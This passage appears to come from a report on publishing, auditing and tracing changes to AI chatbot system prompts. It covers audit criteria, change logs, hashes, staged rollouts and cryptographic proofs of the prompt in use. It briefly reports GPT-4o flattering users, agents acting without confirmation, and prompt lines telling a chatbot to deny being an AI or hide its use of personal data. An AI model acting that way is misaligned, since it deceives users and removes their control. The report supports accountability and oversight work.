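Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt. The most popular options were setting their own preferences (20%), choosing between presets (15%) and having the prompt adapt automatically (14%). Only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions, and some worried that their edits would make the answers worse.

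The survey was small, and 44% of its participants used AI at least daily, so its results probably don't generalize well to people who rarely use it. Ticking a box also takes little effort, so it doesn't show that people would read a 3,000-word prompt, and most probably wouldn't. The full text can still help them indirectly if journalists and researchers read it, and a short notice after each important edit would suit everyone else.

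### Principles without the text

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behavior the company wants but not how the company produces it, because the methods may change while the goal stays the same. A reader can use the Spec to judge whether an odd reply is intended or a mistake, which is hard to do from a long prompt full of tool instructions.

In the Spec, OpenAI commits never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also promises further transparency when it adapts the model's behavior "in significant ways", for example through system messages or because of local laws.

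Outsiders can't check the first promise without the system messages, and OpenAI decides for itself what counts as significant under the second.

OpenAI could reply that people should judge its models by their behavior. It has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's rules as possible. These tests can show that a model breaks a rule, but not whether the prompt, the weights or a filter is responsible. OpenAI also writes the Spec for up to three months in the future, so a failed test may only mean that training hasn't caught up. Published principles and published prompts provide different information, so neither replaces the other.

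### Showing the text only to regulators

Submitting the whole prompt, including tool descriptions, to a regulator is an attractive compromise for companies with a real commercial secret, because it keeps the prompt from competitors and attackers. Unlike a blogger comparing leaked prompts, the regulator could also have legal powers to punish a false submission.

Governments already ask for prompt records in some of their own projects. Neumann and colleagues cite British guidance that public-sector teams should document system prompts. They also describe an Australian trial in which language models evaluate applications from government suppliers. Changes to the prompts are controlled so that the agency can reproduce the results.

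But confidential disclosure would directly benefit only regulators. A user whose chatbot changed overnight would still have no explanation, and a researcher couldn't repeat a study. Confidentiality could also make political pressure harder to detect. If an official persuaded the company to delete a rule the official disliked, the public wouldn't see the rule or its removal. The regulator's copy may also be out of date.

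### Confidential review by auditors

Lin and colleagues accept that companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as security and protecting their designs. They propose that developers submit prompts to independent auditors before release. Prompts that meet the standard could receive a public certificate, and those that fail would get a report and advice on fixing them. The researchers' method, Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance (AISPA), uses eight criteria. The examples below paraphrase lines from real prompts.

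| Criterion | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | State that the assistant isn't a person | Never admit to being an AI |
| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Skip a senseless command without telling the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Never reveal that a reply uses personal information |
| Safe actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command shows no result, assume it worked |
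| User control | Do what the user asked and nothing more | Steer the conversation somewhere new unasked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above users' requests | Apply no further content policies |
| Harm prevention | Respond first to a person's distress | Refuse to offer support on emotional topics |
| Fairness | Stay polite and neutral | Say anything, even if it is offensive |

To try the method, the researchers collected prompts for 88 commercial products from six public collections. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed relevant passages, six trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed.

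The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset has 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. Only 74 of the labels, or 3%, were for problematic instructions, spread across 34 of the 88 products. All but one product had at least one protective instruction, and 21 had protective instructions under all eight criteria. Problems with user control were the most common, often because a prompt instructed an agent to act without asking for confirmation.

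Another 29 passages were too ambiguous to classify. One was the instruction "Never end or suggest ending the conversation", which could be meant as friendliness or as a way to keep lonely people talking. Even experts with the full text and a detailed rulebook sometimes couldn't decide, so a certificate would depend partly on who reviewed the prompt.

Anthropic had the best results, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Venice was the only company with more problematic labels (3.0) than protective ones (2.0). An Anthropic model made the first selection of passages, but people reviewed its choices, so the model's bias probably doesn't explain the result. Repeating the first step with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

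Prompt length is a bigger problem. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4, which the researchers interpret as growing attention to users. But the average prompt also grew, from about 9,000 to over 30,000 characters. By these figures, protective labels per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3, so the number of labels rose mainly because prompts got longer.

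The method also evaluates the prompt's text, not the product's replies. An auditor would surely have flagged WhatsApp's instruction about regulators. But an instruction to match the tone of a post looks harmless, and xAI learned only through experiments that it had contributed to Grok's antisemitic replies. Claude Code's 25-word limit would probably have been outside the audit's scope because it concerned style, not users' rights. A reviewer would need to test the product to find faults like these.

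### Reviewing a prompt that changes every day

A review before release covers the prompt as it is at the time of the review. Lin and colleagues mention repeated audits but don't specify which edits would require a new audit.

The auditors' workload depends heavily on how often companies edit their prompts. Claude Opus 5 had two published prompt edits in 108 days, or about seven a year. If all 88 products changed that often, auditors would have about 600 edits to review each year. If every product changed daily, they would have about 32,000, far too many for three experts to discuss.

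Auditors could usually review only the changed lines. The average product in the study had about 21 labeled passages, and most edits would affect few of them. But a new line can interact with an old one, as Claude Code's length limits did with other edits, so auditors would occasionally have to review and test the whole prompt again.

Urgent edits can't wait for approval. When GPT-4o began flattering users, OpenAI changed its prompt late on a Sunday night. A workable scheme would have to let companies make such edits at once and have auditors check them soon afterwards. Until the auditors had checked an edit, the certificate would apply only to the old prompt.

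Confidential review could catch deceptive instructions in products whose makers would never publish their prompts. For a widely used chatbot, it seems a poor substitute for publication, because users would learn only that the prompt had passed review.

### Where the two sides really disagree

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement over publishing system prompts, but not the part about rights. Lin and colleagues link each of their criteria to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Someone who thinks people are entitled to know the rules a chatbot applies to them will want those rules published even if few people read them, while someone who sees a prompt as ordinary company property will want proof of harm first.

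Researchers need a direct comparison to determine whether publishing a system prompt makes a product less secure. Two equally skilled teams could test the same product for the same length of time, one with the system prompt and one without it. If the team with the prompt found a much larger number of serious weaknesses, companies would have a good reason to withhold at least the safety rules. If the results were similar, the main objection to publication would be much weaker.

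The two sides also disagree about how much a prompt reveals. Researchers could test this by showing experts real prompt edits, asking them to predict how the replies would change, and then running both versions. If the experts did little better than chance, prompts would still be evidence of a company's intentions, but regulators would learn more from testing the product's behavior.

There is little evidence on whether publishing system prompts deters companies from writing problematic ones. In the AISPA audit, Grok's main chatbot prompts had four problematic labels for Grok 1, six for Grok 2 and none for Grok 4, which came out after xAI began publishing its prompts. But the number had begun to fall before xAI started publishing, and it rose to two for Grok 4.2. ChatGPT's prompts had almost no problematic labels throughout, although OpenAI never published them. A better test would compare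 many companies' prompts from before and after they began publishing, using copies whose dates and completeness the companies had confirmed.

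## What would make these changes traceable?

To trace an odd chatbot reply, an investigator has to find out which configuration produced it and what the company had changed from the previous configuration. A published system prompt provides only part of this information.

### A record of the whole system

A full record would identify the model and every part of the product layer, along with when each change took effect and how many users received it. For long texts, the record can use a hash, which is a short string that a program calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a one-letter edit gives a completely different one.

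A record for an invented health app might look like this:

```
Product:            Family Health Assistant, phone app
System version:     2026-11-18.2 (replaces 2026-11-18.1)
Model:              examplemodel-4-1
Prompt template:    hash 7c1e...a904
Tool descriptions:  hash e25b...17d0
Filter policy:      medicines-12
Routing policy:     routes-5
Context rules:      history-9
Default settings:   medium reasoning effort, 800-token limit
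In effect from:     18 November 2026, 14:05 UTC
Share of users:     10%, chosen at random
What changed:       prompt template
Reason:             give no children's dose without a label
```

Suppose a parent complains that the app gave a dose from memory at 14:30 that day. The time alone doesn't identify which prompt the app was using, because 90% of users still had the old one. If the app attaches the system version to every reply, the investigator can look up the prompt.

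A hash lets outsiders check a leaked copy of the prompt without revealing the prompt itself. If the leaked text has the same hash, it is genuine and complete. A different hash is harder to interpret, because a single missing space can cause it.

The record needs to cover tool descriptions because companies move instructions into them from the system prompt. When Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by over 80%, it moved guidance on code review into files that the agent loads when needed, and instructions for using tools into the tools' descriptions. A log of the system prompt alone would show this text as deleted, even though Claude Code could still receive it. Copes noticed a similar shift toward tools in the prompts for the Claude apps.

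A hash of the template wouldn't have revealed the July 2025 fault in Grok, because other software added the old instructions. To catch a fault like that, a company also has to save or hash the complete input for each reply. A hash of the complete input changes with almost every message, so it is useful as evidence in an investigation but not as a version number.

### Did Anthropic keep its promises?

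After Claude Code's problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised several controls:

- A broad set of evaluations for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, run separately for each model.
- More tests that remove lines from the prompt to measure their effects.
- New software that makes prompt edits easier to review and audit.
- Guidance to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model.
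- A waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release for any change that could make the agent less capable.
- More staff using exactly the same version as the public.

The best evidence that Anthropic followed through comes from an interview three months later, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that the system prompt has a code owner, a person who must approve every edit to it. They didn't say whether this rule was new.

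Wu described a set of external evaluations and a larger set of internal ones. The team was also adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as finishing two of a task's five parts and then stopping to ask whether to continue. When Willison asked whether the team could be certain that an edit improved the product, she answered, "We don't have complete confidence." She didn't say whether every edit goes through all the evaluations.

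Claude Code also now has a different system prompt for each model, which fits the promise about model-specific instructions. Separate prompts could have prevented the length limits written for Opus 4.7 from also affecting two older models.

There is less evidence for the other promises. Wu said new features go first to staff and some early customers, and Anthropic releases them only if enough people keep using them. But she was describing features, not prompt edits. Testing features early also means some staff use a different version from the public, and Anthropic hasn't published how many staff now use the public version.

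The 80% cut was a large test of these controls. Anthropic's announcement gives examples of the old and new wording. For example, the old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, while the new one tells it to match the surrounding code. But the announcement, dated 24 July, doesn't give the date the cut took effect. Wu and Shihipar had already discussed the cut at an event earlier that month, so a user who noticed a difference in early July couldn't use the announcement to work out when the prompt had changed.

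Review is also getting harder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the product's code and that, according to Anthropic, nobody has a complete mental model of it. Wu said that people still review critical changes but that an automated reviewer increasingly handles the rest alone. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the reviewer's tests. That should help with repeated mistakes, but the reasoning bug came from an unfamiliar interaction among three systems.

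### How long should a gradual release take?

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else. Suppose an app has 100,000 sessions a day and 1% of them get the new version. Users complain about 2% of sessions on the old version and 3% on the new one. With the same error limits as in the calculation for Claude Code, the company needs about 2,300 sessions on the new version to detect the difference reliably, which takes a little over two days.

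A fault that affects only some sessions takes much longer to find. Suppose complaints rise from 2% to 3%, but only in sessions that users resume after an hour. If these make up a tenth of all sessions, the overall rate rises to just 2.1%, which would take about 160 days to detect. Analyzing the resumed sessions separately would shorten this to 23 days. Also giving the new version to 10% of users would shorten it to about two and a half days, but would expose ten times as many people to the fault.

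Companies have to decide in advance which groups to examine. They also need to keep the previous version ready so they can switch back as soon as they find a problem.

### A browsable history of Claude's prompts

Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps, but they are long and hard to compare by eye. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, used Claude Code to turn them into a change history. The agent split Anthropic's page into separate files for each model and model family, then stored each version in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. It backdated each version to match the date on Anthropic's page.

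Readers can then compare versions with Git's ordinary commands, or use its `blame` command to see when each line last changed.

In September, Willison had Claude Fable 5.1 build a better version, which checks Anthropic's pages once a day. He chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to summarize each change, partly because Claude's own system prompt might influence Claude's summaries. According to one summary, the Fable 5.1 prompt had dropped rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting users to continue the conversation. Having all the prompts in one place also let Willison use a script to find that the Fable 5.1 prompt was the first to link to websites outside Anthropic's own.

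The history makes Anthropic's record easier to use but not more complete, since its text and dates all come from Anthropic's pages.

Outsiders can learn more about Claude Code because it runs on users' computers. Zechner (2025) added code that saves every request and response, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, which Claude Code's own conversation logs omit. The team behind Piebald, another software product, maintains a list of Claude Code's prompts and updates it within minutes of each release. By 22 June 2026, the list's changelog covered 216 versions.

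Recorded requests could have exposed the reasoning bug too, because every request the faulty software sent after a long break included an instruction to discard old reasoning. Someone would still have had to notice that instruction. For ChatGPT and Grok, recording requests can't capture instructions that the company adds on its own servers.

For those products, the company has to publish the prompt text, ideally with software that releases a prompt and adds it to the public log in one step, so that the release fails if publication does. Anthropic already generates Claude Code's online release notes automatically from a file on GitHub, though the notes omit any change that nobody wrote in the file. The notes for 9 November record a new default Fable model.

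A log should also make it hard to alter old entries unnoticed. One method is to hash every entry and combine the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. If the company alters an old entry, the final hash changes, and anyone who saved the earlier one can detect the alteration. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses such a log for tool calls. Its software runs a call only after checking it against a policy, signing it and logging it.

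### Proving which text was in use

A company could publish one prompt and run another. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, describes a signed receipt for each call to a model. Each receipt includes a unique identifier and a hash of the request, which could help detect later tampering. But the August revision isn't meant to establish which software environment ran the model, so the company could still sign a false statement.

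Special hardware offers more protection. A chip can measure the software running on it and sign the result, which users can compare with the expected value. Users must trust the chip's maker, however. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, notes that NVIDIA's guarantee for its H100 chips excludes sophisticated physical attacks. It concludes that the proof a company can show an auditor today is a log, and that this logging is off by default on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models.

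*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a prototype that needs neither special hardware nor trust in the provider. The provider publishes a code that commits it to particular weights, hidden prompts and sampling rules without revealing them. The model runs as usual while software records intermediate results. Another program then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct, and anyone can check this proof on an ordinary computer.

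If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that k random pieces all miss the problem is:

`(1 − σ)^k`

If half of the calculation is wrong and 105 pieces are sampled, the chance that the errors go undetected is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. At the default setting, errors in slightly less than half of the calculation could still go undetected. Detecting a different system prompt or a lower reasoning effort doesn't depend on this sampling, because the proof checks both directly against the commitment.

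A provider that edited its hidden prompt would have to publish a new code, so users would learn that the prompt had changed even if its text stayed secret. To prove that a published prompt was the one in use, the provider would have to show that it matched the code.

The method isn't ready for a large chatbot. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song also hasn't yet proved that this version of the method keeps everything secret. Separate classifiers would need their own commitments.

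### Which measures would have helped?

The table shows how these measures might have helped in the documented cases. "Prevented" means the measure would probably have stopped the problem before it reached users, and "limited" means fewer people would have encountered it. "Exposed" means outsiders could have learned what changed, and "dated" means they could have learned only when it changed. A dash means little or no help.

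| Measure | Grok, February and May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude Code length limits | Claude Code reasoning bug | WhatsApp notes | ChatGPT router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced review | Prevented | Perhaps prevented | – | – | – | – |
| Full evaluation | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented | Prevented | Perhaps prevented | – | – |
| Gradual release, quick reversal | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | – | – |
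| Automatic log of instructions | Exposed | Perhaps exposed | Exposed | – | Exposed | – |
| System version on replies | Dated | Dated | Dated | Dated | Dated | Exposed |
| Notice to users | – | – | Exposed | – | Exposed | Exposed |
| Proof of the text in use | Dated | Dated | – | – | – | Exposed |

Review would have helped most when one employee acted alone, provided the software had blocked the release of any text without a second person's approval. To prevent Grok's July fault, the approval rule would also have had to cover code that adds text to the prompt. An evaluation could have caught that fault only if it included hostile threads, and the reasoning bug only if it included sessions left idle for an hour.

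Internal controls would have done little about WhatsApp's notes or ChatGPT's router, because both companies intended those changes. An automatic log would have exposed the notes only if it included instructions attached to help pages. Saltman could narrow down when the notes were removed to a period of about 52 hours, but outsiders still can't tell when they were added.

A version label on each reply would have revealed ChatGPT's routing between models if the label included the model's name, as Claude's does. Claude Code users can already read the prompt as it leaves their computers, so a server-side proof of which prompt was used would add little.

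A company can only give notice of a change it knows about, so a notice wouldn't have helped with Grok's unauthorized edits or with the reasoning bug before Anthropic discovered it. Someone LeadDev interviewed suggests that providers explain what changed, when, who was affected and how they will prevent it from happening again. Companies don't always announce changes in detail, even when they want people to notice them. In summer 2025, Willison had to reverse engineer two major new features of the Claude apps because Anthropic had announced them only in short posts on Twitter.

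### Costs and compromises

Mandatory tests and waiting periods can delay an urgent fix, such as OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's prompt. A company could review an emergency edit after making it, as with outside audits. It could also skip the waiting period when returning to an earlier, tested version. It can still record the edit in both cases, because software can save the text and time automatically.

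Ten experiments with two options each can produce 1,024 versions of a product, but the company needs to describe only the 20 options, once each. The version label on each reply can then list the ten options that applied.

Long records are a harder problem. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (Alejandro AR, 2026) counted 385 versions and 5,132 changelog entries between 2 April 2025 and 3 September 2026. That is about ten entries a day, too many for most users to follow.

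A company could publish a full record for researchers and a short summary for everyone else. But summaries can miss important changes. Willison instructs GPT-5.6 Luna to select only the most interesting changes and skip routine ones, which could leave out a line like Claude Code's 25-word limit. The full record therefore has to stay available so someone who notices a problem later can search it.

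Filter details can help attackers, but a company can disclose that it changed its thresholds without publishing them. It could give a version number, a date and the general subject of the change, then release the details after replacing the filter. Attackers would learn that their old methods were worth testing again, but they could also discover this by trying them.

The company could publish a hash of the details on the first day to show later that it hadn't rewritten a delayed disclosure. A plain hash of "threshold = 0.8" would be easy to crack by trying different numbers, so the company should first add a long random string. Once it released the string and the threshold, anyone could recalculate the hash and check that it matched the published one, which would show that the threshold hadn't been changed.
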